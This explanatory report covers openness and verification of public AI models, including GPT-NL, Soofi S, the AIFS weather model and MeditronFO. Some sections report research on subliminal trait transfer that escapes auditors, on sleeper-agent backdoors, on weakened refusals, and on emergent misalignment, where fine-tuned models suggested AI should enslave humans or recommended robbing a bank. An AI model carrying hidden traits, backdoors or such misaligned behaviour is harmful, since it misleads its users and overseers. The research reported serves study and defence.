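*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this over ten generations. Each model was a fresh copy of the same original, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls. The first students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation 21.1%, while the untouched original never did in 300 answers.

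The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that normally precedes a conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. An auditor who tested the models only in that setting would have missed the trait.

Ordinary sentences can pass on a trait, just as numbers can. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a student model picked up a preference from accurate paraphrases of unrelated text. A preference for dolphins rose by about the same amount, 18 or 19 percentage points, whether the text was unrelated to the preference or contradicted it.

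This could be a concern for public models, because many of them learn from text that other models wrote. GPT-NL's developers used Microsoft's Phi-4 to rewrite facts from Wikidata. Much of Soofi S's data comes from Nvidia's published collections, which include rephrased web pages, and its German data includes machine translations. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of an otherwise transparent model must also partly trust whoever made the models that wrote its training text.

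The risk seems small in these cases, however, because subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start as the same or very similar models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen in either direction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. Vo and colleagues also cite work in which the effect disappeared when researchers trained all of a student's weights instead of a small set of added weights. All of the weights in GPT-NL and Soofi S were trained from scratch.

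Preference training may be more exposed to trait transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that a developer's choice of which comparisons to include can pass on a trait such as sycophancy, even to a different kind of model. Its tool recovered a description of the trait from the data, so publishing preference data could become more useful as such tools improve. Preventing the transfer is harder than detecting it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that one earlier defence only stops the student model from expressing a trait, and requires several datasets, most of them clean. A more direct precaution is to test the teacher model, but a developer can do this only if it has recorded which model wrote which data.

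### GPT-NL and the promise about sleeper agents

In a March 2026 presentation, TNO gave five reasons for choosing GPT-NL. One is that organisations can work securely, even with confidential material, by running the model on their own premises, where TNO says they are "met zekerheid beschermd tegen sleeper-agents" (protected with certainty against sleeper agents). A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a trigger activates the backdoor.

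Running a model in-house does have security benefits. Confidential documents stay in the building, and if the machine has no outside connection, a sabotaged model cannot send them anywhere. GPT-NL also can't have inherited a backdoor from another developer's weights. But any backdoor GPT-NL acquired during its own training would be in the file the customer installs. A model with a backdoor could leave a drug allergy out of a discharge summary without connecting to the internet.

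TNO could promise certainty only if it knew that the training data contained no harmful text. Van Oort and colleagues state that the public part of the data includes curated material from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages by all kinds of authors. The team's strict licence rules exclude most of the web, which probably lowers the risk, but checking a page's licence doesn't show what a model might learn from it. The published corpus also covers only pretraining, and TNO's presentation lists about another 170 million tokens of fine-tuning data.

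GPT-NL had its own cybersecurity team and a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues describe the security work as separate from development, to keep the assessment objective. This is a reason for some confidence in the model but not a guarantee, because no test can try every possible trigger for a backdoor, and Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that nobody could detect even with the weights.

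None of this suggests that GPT-NL has a backdoor. TNO could reasonably claim that in-house use protects confidential documents and that careful data selection makes poisoning less likely, but the words "with certainty" go well beyond the evidence.

The project's documents also disagree about which model GPT-NL's design is based on. TNO's presentation names Meta's Llama 3, while de Oliveira Filho and colleagues name Google's Gemma 3. Inspecting the weights would settle this, but reading the training data wouldn't.

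### Lawful text that developers cannot publish

GPT-NL's licensed news articles are probably safer from tampering than its web pages. Editors selected the articles and publishers supplied them directly, so a stranger would have had little chance to add a few hundred documents. But TNO's licence for the articles prevents outsiders from reading them.

Soofi S has the same problem with Genios, a commercial collection of 193 million articles from 916 German newspaper and trade-press archives. Droste and colleagues publish statistics about the collection but not its text. They calculate that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the training data, since Genios made up only 1.3% of the first and longest phase. But only 7.2% of that phase was German text, so Genios supplied nearly a fifth of the German. Someone investigating how Soofi S writes about a German political party might find that the most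 relevant articles are in Genios.

Whether this counts as open depends on the definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, allows an open-source AI model to use data that its developer documents but cannot share. A stricter proposal for Europe would require that anyone be allowed to redistribute every training token. Droste and colleagues acknowledge that Soofi S meets the first definition but fails the second because of Genios.

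Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that good proprietary data improves models, but they expect few owners to let developers publish it. A public developer that had to release all its training data might therefore have to do without modern newspapers and patient records.

One compromise would be to let outsiders search the licensed text without downloading it. TNO could in principle offer this for GPT-NL using OLMoTrace, which can work with any model if the organisation running it has all the training data. Publishers might object even to showing short extracts, and users would have to trust that the index was complete. A few auditors could instead read the text under a confidentiality agreement and check for particular problems, but the mistake in Soofi S was found because anyone could inspect the training data.

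## Weather models: checking against what happened

Outsiders can judge a weather model without reading its training data, because the weather it predicts arrives within days. This makes AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the strongest case for models that are public, open and narrow. AIFS turns numbers that describe the atmosphere now into numbers that describe it six hours later, and it can't write or hold a conversation.

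### How AIFS makes a forecast

A conventional weather model uses the laws of physics to calculate how air moves, warms and cools. ECMWF still runs one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AIFS instead predicts from patterns in past weather, as Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*. Its input is two snapshots of the atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours ago. Each gives the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at the surface and at 13 levels above it, on a grid with points about 30 kilometres apart. To look further ahead, the model treats its own output as the newest snapshot:

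state(+6 h) = f(state(now), state(−6 h))

state(+12 h) = f(state(+6 h), state(now))

After 60 such steps, the forecast reaches 15 days. The first ten days take about two and a half minutes on a single GPU.

ECMWF pretrained AIFS on data for 1979 to 2022 from ERA5, its public reconstruction of the world's weather. ERA5 combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate conditions everywhere, including places that had no instruments. During 260,000 training steps, AIFS learned to predict the weather six hours ahead by minimising squared error. ECMWF then fine-tuned it on operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. These are also estimates of the whole atmosphere, but forecasters make each one on the day as the starting point for that day's forecast. During fine-tuning, ECMWF fed the model's predictions back in as input, extending the forecasts from one step to twelve, because a small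 error in one step carries over into the next. All of this training took about three days on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy.

AIFS Single produces one forecast, while AIFS ENS produces an ensemble of about 50 slightly different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF publishes the weights of both models, the software for training them and a training-ready copy of ERA5. Anyone can download the forecasts for free as soon as they are ready.

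AIFS still depends on IFS, the physics-based system. Every AIFS forecast starts from an IFS analysis, and ECMWF used no direct observations to train the current AIFS ENS. When ECMWF tried the first AIFS ENS on starting data from an upcoming version of IFS, the forecasts got worse, although the weights were the same. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a new version on data from the new IFS and switched both systems over on 12 May 2026. A hospital could have the same problem if it replaced the records software that supplies a model's notes, even if it left the model unchanged.

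### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists use "verification" to mean comparing a forecast with what happened. ECMWF compares AIFS forecasts with later analyses and with readings from weather stations and balloons. The grid has more than 500,000 points, so four 15-day forecasts a day contain at least 120 million predictions of surface temperature. Forecasts for neighbouring points tend to be right or wrong together, so these amount to far fewer than 120 million separate tests, but they still provide a lot of evidence. Most hospital paperwork can't be checked this way, because no instrument measures the right answer a few days later.

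The most common score for a single forecast is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − observed)²)

Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 degrees average 1.5 degrees, but their RMSE is about 1.7 because squaring gives large errors more weight.

RMSE also rewards vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecaster who picks a town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 in both towns, which gives an RMSE of about 14 over many storms. A forecaster who always predicts 20 for both towns never predicts a storm but has a lower RMSE of 10.

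For ensembles, meteorologists use the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two members drawn independently from the ensemble, and E means the average over all draws. Lower scores are better. The first term measures how far the members are from the observed value, and the second lowers the score as the members spread further apart.

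Suppose three ensemble members predict 2, 4 and 6 millimetres of rain, and 5 millimetres fall. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The nine possible pairs of draws, including each member paired with itself, differ by 1.78 on average, and half of that is 0.89. The CRPS is therefore 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. A single forecast of 4 millimetres has no spread, so its score is its error, 1. On average, forecasters get the best CRPS by reporting the probabilities they believe, without understating or overstating their confidence.

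The formula gives small ensembles slightly worse scores. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI and physics-based ensembles, uses a "fair" version that leaves out comparisons of a member with itself. The fair version gives 0.33 in this example, so scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same version.

### How well AIFS does

AIFS beats IFS, the physics-based system, on most measures. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors in forecasts several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% lower. Its rainfall forecasts are about 10% better, which gives half a day to a day of extra warning. Moldovan and colleagues found a similar advantage of 12 to 24 hours for conditions higher in the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere in 2023, so a six-day AIFS forecast was about as good as a five-day or five-and-a-half-day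 IFS forecast.

The same comparisons show where AIFS is weak. AIFS Single, which is trained on squared error, blurs its forecasts, as the second forecaster did. It predicts too little heavy rain and too few completely clear or completely overcast skies. AIFS places tropical cyclones more accurately than IFS but underestimates their strength.

An older fault shows how useful it is to have a right answer to check against. Before it became operational, AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall and often predicted drizzle where none fell. Moldovan and colleagues traced both to the training. If the model predicted −0.2 millimetres for a dry place, training pushed the number up exactly as much as when it predicted 0.25 and 0.45 fell, so dry places drifted into drizzle. They added a last step that turns every negative number into zero before the error is calculated. In a five-day test forecast,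 about 30% of grid points were dry, compared with about 10% for a copy trained without that step. Station readings confirmed that the new version had much less false drizzle.

During the public peer review of *AIFS 1.1.0* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, one referee objected that the better scores might only mean that the new model's forecasts were blurrier. The final paper answered this objection by adding a measurement of fine detail, which showed no loss compared with the previous AIFS. However, AIFS Single still smooths its forecasts more than a physics-based model does.

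ECMWF does much of this scoring itself, but outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's scores, because anyone can save today's forecast and compare it with next week's weather. An auditor of a general chatbot has no comparably easy test.

### A private model that passes the same tests

Google DeepMind's hurricane model belongs to a company, but outsiders can check it in much the same way, by measuring how far the storm's centre was from its predicted position. The US National Hurricane Center did this for storms in the eastern Pacific in 2025. For forecasts two to five days ahead, it found that the model "performed considerably better than all of the other individual models", according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*. The model also beat the Center's official forecast.

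DeepMind's model continued to do well in 2026. By September it had predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific (WPLG Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Two seasons of scores are good evidence of the model's accuracy, though a single storm proves little. The center now ranks the model among its best tools (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

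Evaluators didn't need the weights or the training data to establish this, because the task was narrow, the forecasts came out before the storms arrived, and a public agency recorded where the storms went. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested another Google model, WeatherNext 2, using an archive of its forecasts, without running the model. They consider open weights valuable, but say that accessible forecast archives are what make fair comparisons practical.

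The comparison suggests that narrow scope and public observations matter more than ownership for checking a weather model's behaviour, but it is only one comparison, and the two models differ in other ways too. Public institutions are also essential to both models. Google trained WeatherNext 2 first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, and the model needs those analyses to start each forecast. If governments stopped paying for weather stations, balloons and analyses, Google's models would lose much of their input, and everyone would lose the record used to check them.

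Openness still helps in some situations. A forecast published in advance can't have been adjusted to fit the outcome, but one generated afterwards for a past year might come from a model trained on data from that year. To rule this out, the tester needs to know when the training data ended, which is a claim about provenance. Zhongwei Zhang, a statistician who tests these models on extreme weather, told Physics World that some of the newest models from large technology companies are not publicly available, which complicates this testing. Open weights and code also let researchers retrain a model to find the cause of a fault, as ECMWF did with the drizzle.

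Public scores can disappear too. In 2025 ECMWF ran models from Google DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and Nvidia every day and published charts of their results alongside its own. It stopped producing those charts when it upgraded AIFS in May 2026.

### Weather beyond the record

Daily scoring provides the least evidence about the rarest weather, which is often the most dangerous. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of such weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They looked for places where the temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid point and time separately.

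Three leading AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) forecast these records less accurately than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model at almost every range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data and that warning systems should not yet rely on them alone.

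Two studies from October 2026 dispute that explanation. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each produce a single forecast and learn mainly to predict an average. Suppose 36, 38 and 40 degrees are equally likely on a given day. The best single forecast under RMSE is 38, but someone who later checks only the days that reached 40 will find that forecast two degrees too low every time.

Ensembles avoid this problem because some of their members can predict the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than any member of the IFS ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the IFS share to between 9% and 16%, but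 the AI ensembles still scored better overall.

The AI systems did less well against readings from individual weather stations. About half of the record highs at stations were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with just over 60% for IFS. The AI systems were therefore better than IFS, but a city relying on one would still have had no warning of many local records.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles usually beat IFS on record heat and cold, but results for wind were mixed. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from fewer false alarms, and it was no better on the records that did occur. The most extreme heat category contained only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave.

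A local record may also resemble weather elsewhere in the model's training data. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so these studies don't show how a model would handle weather unlike anything it was trained on. AIFS forecast, ten days ahead, a rare snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025, earlier than IFS did. Moldovan and colleagues found no clear precedent for the storm in the training data. But they chose the case themselves, and a referee asked how many extreme events they had examined and how often AIFS had raised a false alarm.

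None of these studies of records tested AIFS. The two that favour AI used data from 2022, a year ECMWF included in AIFS's training data, so a fair test of AIFS would need a later year.

ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses are both careful estimates of the same weather, but they differ on which records were broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in one and 795,818 in the other, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The ranking of the models can change with the dataset, because a model tends to do better on the one it was trained to reproduce. ECMWF produces both datasets as well as AIFS, so the ground truth for AIFS comes partly from its own developer. Weather stations are a more independent check, although their readings also feed into both datasets.

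### Choosing which errors count

Even with perfect observations, somebody has to decide which mistakes are worse, and that choice can change which model scores better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model with three AI models that give single forecasts. The physics-based model usually scored better when they counted only the cases in which a record was broken. The AI models generally did better on scores that emphasise extremes but also include false alarms.

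The table applies three of the scoring rules to a town whose heat record is 40 degrees.

| Forecast and outcome | Ordinary squared error | Squared error, record days only | Squared error weighted towards records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 39, reached 41 (missed record) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Forecast 41, reached 39 (false alarm) | 4 | Not counted | 3 |

The middle rule encourages forecasters to predict records constantly, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. The last rule penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A health service that fears an unannounced heatwave might prefer something closer to the middle rule, while a port that loses money every time it closes might prefer the last one.

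Ensembles let users make part of this choice themselves. Suppose opening cooling centres costs a city €10,000 and would prevent €200,000 of harm in a record heatwave. Opening them is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a heatwave is above 5%. A business with higher costs could wait for a higher probability. Both need probabilities they can trust. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts made three days ahead against the operational analyses. They found that heat records happened about as often as the AI ensembles predicted, but nearly 1.5 times as often as the uncorrected IFS ensemble predicted.

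Other choices affect the model before any user sees a forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the model, lists the weight that training gives to each kind of error. The developers set most of the weights so that the main variables count about equally. Errors near the ground count up to five times as much as errors high in the atmosphere. This is sensible because most people need forecasts for conditions near the ground, but it is still a choice about whom the forecast should serve.

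Global averages also depend on how each place is weighted. Van Velthoven and colleagues weight each grid point by its area, as is common, so a square kilometre of empty desert counts as much as one in a crowded city. A model can have the best global average and still offer little benefit in some regions. Wessel and colleagues found that Africa was among the regions where the AI ensembles had the smallest advantage on heat records. An outsider can measure regional performance for any model whose forecasts are public. To change that performance, a weather service would need either a developer willing to alter the training or the code, data and computers to train its own version.

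## Medical and other specialist language models: does narrow training give narrow behaviour?

Developers of medical language models have no equivalent of the weather record to check answers against, so they rely on exam questions and doctors' opinions. Most developers also start from a general model, so a hospital needs to know both whether medical training keeps the model within medicine and whether it makes the model better at medicine. Researchers can examine both questions unusually closely in EPFL's MeditronFO because its developers have published nearly everything.

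### How EPFL trained MeditronFO

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, describe how they fine-tuned six general models on the same 533,888 medical questions and answers. The questions are of four kinds:

- 195,538 come from seven public collections of exam questions and patients' questions.
- 184,540 are new questions in the same style.
- 129,767 test the content of 14,192 clinical guidelines. About half of these guidelines come from the website Drugs.com, and others from bodies such as the World Health Organization.
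- 24,043 are invented patient cases, modelled on cases that clinicians wrote to catch models out.

OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b wrote the last three kinds. It also wrote the answers to all four, which makes it the teacher model for the whole project, and users have to trust that it passed on no unwanted traits. When a question had a recorded right option, the team gave the teacher eight attempts and dropped the question if it never chose that option. This removed about 8% of the multiple-choice questions. For the public exam questions, the filter checks the teacher's answers against ones set by people. But gpt-oss-120b set the right answers to the new questions itself, so there the filter mostly tests whether its answers are consistent.

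The team also searched the training questions, about 600,000 in all, for text that overlapped with the tests it planned to use. It removed 4,197 questions, nearly all from the public collections. Without this step, the team could have scored MeditronFO on test material it had been trained on, as Soofi S's developers did with their model.

Four clinicians helped write the instructions for generating questions. They narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments, for example, because it could backfire in places with few resources. One clinician then read 60 items from an earlier version of the data and rejected ten (16.7%), six for factual errors and four for unsafe recommendations. With so few items, the true rejection rate could have been anywhere from 9% to 28%. In response, the team regenerated answers that had been cut short and dropped questions whose answers never matched the recorded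 one.

Two AI models checked samples of the final version and flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of the items. These figures are hard to interpret because, on the 60 items the clinician reviewed, each model had found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. The models had also flagged between 11 and 17 of the 50 items that the clinician accepted.

Because the data is public, a hospital could ask its own doctors to read a few hundred items. It could also afford to repeat the training, which took about three hours on 64 chips for the largest model. The release omits the guidelines because many of their licences forbid redistribution, but it includes a list of sources and the code that collects them.

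### What the training added

The table shows each model before and after training. The medical score is the average of four multiple-choice tests and HealthBench, in which an AI model grades free-text answers against criteria that physicians wrote. The last column comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format.

| Starting model and training | Medical score (%) | Instruction-following (%) |
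|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, EPFL's training | 48.35 → 54.56 | 63.4 → 42.9 |
| Apertus 8B, EPFL's training | 42.39 → 48.26 | 70.1 → 38.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, EPFL's training | 46.96 → 53.91 | 69.3 → 71.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B, EPFL's training | 50.40 → 51.23 | 71.2 → 65.6 |
| EuroLLM 9B, EPFL's training | 39.38 → 42.32 | 59.2 → 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, EPFL's training (control) | 58.02 → 58.65 | 74.7 → 54.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Google's training (MedGemma) | 58.02 → 63.75 | 74.7 → 73.4 |

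The medical version of Apertus 70B made up 40% of the distance between the original Apertus and MedGemma, Google's medical model. That left a gap of 9.2 points. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues included Gemma as a control because its weights are open but its training data is not, and because MedGemma also started from it. The control splits the gap in two:

63.75 − 54.56 = (63.75 − 58.65) + (58.65 − 54.56) = 5.10 + 4.09

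About 5.1 points are associated with Google's training recipe and data, since both models in that comparison started from Gemma. Google has published neither, so outsiders can't tell which part made the difference. All of this advantage comes from the multiple-choice tests. On HealthBench, the control scored slightly higher than MedGemma (56.2% against 54.8%), but slightly lower after a correction for its longer answers.

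The other 4.1 points are associated with the choice of starting model. They can't be attributed to openness alone, because Apertus and Gemma also differ in size, training text and much else. The team also trained Gemma with a lower learning rate and for two passes through the data instead of one. The same data raised Apertus's score by 6.2 points but Gemma's by only 0.6, perhaps because Gemma's earlier training had already covered most of the material.

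Part of the improvement on HealthBench comes from longer answers. Apertus 70B's answers grew from about 3,250 characters to 5,060, and its score rose by 10 points, or 4.6 after correcting for length. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues say that none of the models is intended for clinical use.

### Doctors often disagree about which answer is safer

EPFL also runs MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Researchers often measure agreement between such judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

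κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two doctors compare 100 pairs of discharge summaries. Each doctor calls 70 pairs equally safe, prefers the first summary in 15 and the second in 15. They would agree by chance on 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the pairs. If they actually agree on 68%, kappa is (0.68 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.31.

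The clinicians on MOOVE agreed about safety at almost exactly this level, with a kappa of 0.306. They agreed much better, at 0.615, about which answer suited the clinical setting. These figures come only from pairs on which all the clinicians had picked the same overall winner, so agreement on harder pairs may be lower still. As the example shows, though, kappa can be low even when two doctors give the same verdict most of the time, so the result doesn't prove that doctors have conflicting ideas of safety. It does mean that one doctor's verdict is a poor substitute for ground truth.

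*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagree, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case. Hiring more consistent doctors or choosing different criteria would therefore reduce disagreement only a little.

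The researchers found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. A hospital could therefore get somewhat clearer verdicts by giving its reviewers fuller case notes, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

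Doctors also disagree about patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials in which psychiatrists' agreement on diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28, and a study in which pathologists agreed on only 48% of borderline breast biopsies. The physicians grading HealthBench agreed far more often about clearly good and clearly bad answers than about those in between. So a panel of doctors can probably catch a dangerous discharge summary, but may not be able to tell which of two decent models is safer.

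Replacing the doctors with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. EPFL's judge agreed with the clinicians about safety roughly as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Scores also depend heavily on which model grades the answers. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same HealthBench answers from gpt-oss-120b, the answers scored 59.9% with Google's Gemma 4 and 69.3% with Alibaba's Qwen3.

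### Changes outside medicine

EPFL's medical training also changed how the models behaved on other tasks. Four of the six lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on the instruction-following test. If a hospital tells such a model to list allergies first and stay under 200 words, it might be less likely to comply than the general model it came from. This loss is avoidable, since MedGemma lost only about a point. When the EPFL team trained Apertus on answers from a different teacher, Qwen3.8, the models lost about a third less, so some of the damage seems to come from the teacher's style of answering.

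The models also remained general. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, Apertus 70B's score fell only from 43.2% to 41.1% after medical fine-tuning. This supports the view of Wang, Selbst and colleagues that a general model remains general after fine-tuning. The medical version of Apertus can still answer questions about law or chemistry, but it is worse at following instructions than the original.

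Medical training can also weaken a model's safeguards. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on high-risk medical questions. The share of unsafe answers rose by 59.6 percentage points for one medical model, UltraMedical, but fell by 35.8 points for another, Aloe-Beta, whose developers had included safety examples in the training data. The comparison favours Aloe-Beta because it started from a base model, which had no safety training to lose.

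*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for the same two model families. When the task was to control a robot that assists patients, UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting model and Aloe was less safe. A hospital may therefore learn little about a model's safety in one use from a good result in another.

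Fine-tuning on medical data can weaken a model's refusals much less than fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), one run on medical exam questions left a model's refusals intact. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, the share of harmful requests that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with rose from under 1% to between 53% and 84%, depending on the dataset and the run.

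### When bad training in one field spreads

Training on bad answers in one field can make a model behave badly in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the *Nature* version of their paper, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

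The term covers only behaviour outside the field of training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice. If someone asks that model how to make money quickly and it recommends a gamble, the answer falls outside the term because the model was trained to give such advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong medical advice can cause the effect too. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer from one field, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. A copy trained on wrong advice about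 car maintenance recommended robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Correct answers did not cause broad misalignment, but wrong answers did in every field, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones.

The OpenAI researchers think that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Training on bad advice makes the characters likely to give such advice more active, and the model also shows more of their other behaviour. The evidence for this is fairly strong. The team found a pattern of internal activity that is also typical of toxic speech by fictional and real people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better.

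When the researchers mixed right and wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong, compared with 75% for code. This is the most useful result for a public hospital preparing its own training data. At 5%, the internal pattern was already stronger, although the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment. Open weights would let outsiders look for this pattern too.

By comparison, the clinician who checked the early MeditronFO data found factual errors in 10% of the items. This is below 25%, but the OpenAI researchers warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, since deliberate poisoning can work at much lower percentages. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues list no evaluations that test for emergent misalignment, but anyone could run one because the models are public.

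Later work suggests the effect is common but uneven. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collects 49 fine-tuning datasets from 19 fields, including 41 that researchers had reported to cause it. But within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised in programming. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

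The misalignment can be easy to undo once someone has noticed it. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it, and fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But a hospital that tested its model only on medical questions might never notice the misalignment.

These experiments weaken the argument that a model trained for one field can do harm only in that field. This matters most when the training data contains undetected errors. The experiments don't suggest that careful medical training makes a model malicious.

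### Specialist against general models

If medical training doesn't confine a model, the remaining reason to do it is better medical performance. The best-known comparison is *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with newer models. The published version compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the best general model scored 97.4% on US medical licensing questions, against 89.6% and 88.4% for the clinical tools. The gap was wider on HealthBench, at 88.0% against 62.6% and 61.3%.

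*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Peer reviewers pointed out that general models may have seen the test questions in training. The researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians and had blinded physicians rate the answers, and the general models won again. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had once asked for access to its model for a product of their own. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and says they disclosed their interests properly.

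A rival preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), ranked OpenEvidence first. OpenEvidence helped collect the preprint's data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Two experts not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study told Spichak that its physician ratings were its most convincing part. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that nobody has enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patients' health.

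Comparisons between a medical model and the model it was trained from are cleaner. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in the study. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it.

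The case for specialising is better when a hospital needs a small model in a language other than English. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained models with seven billion weights further on German medical text. After this training, one of the models won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a much larger general model as it had before. It also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

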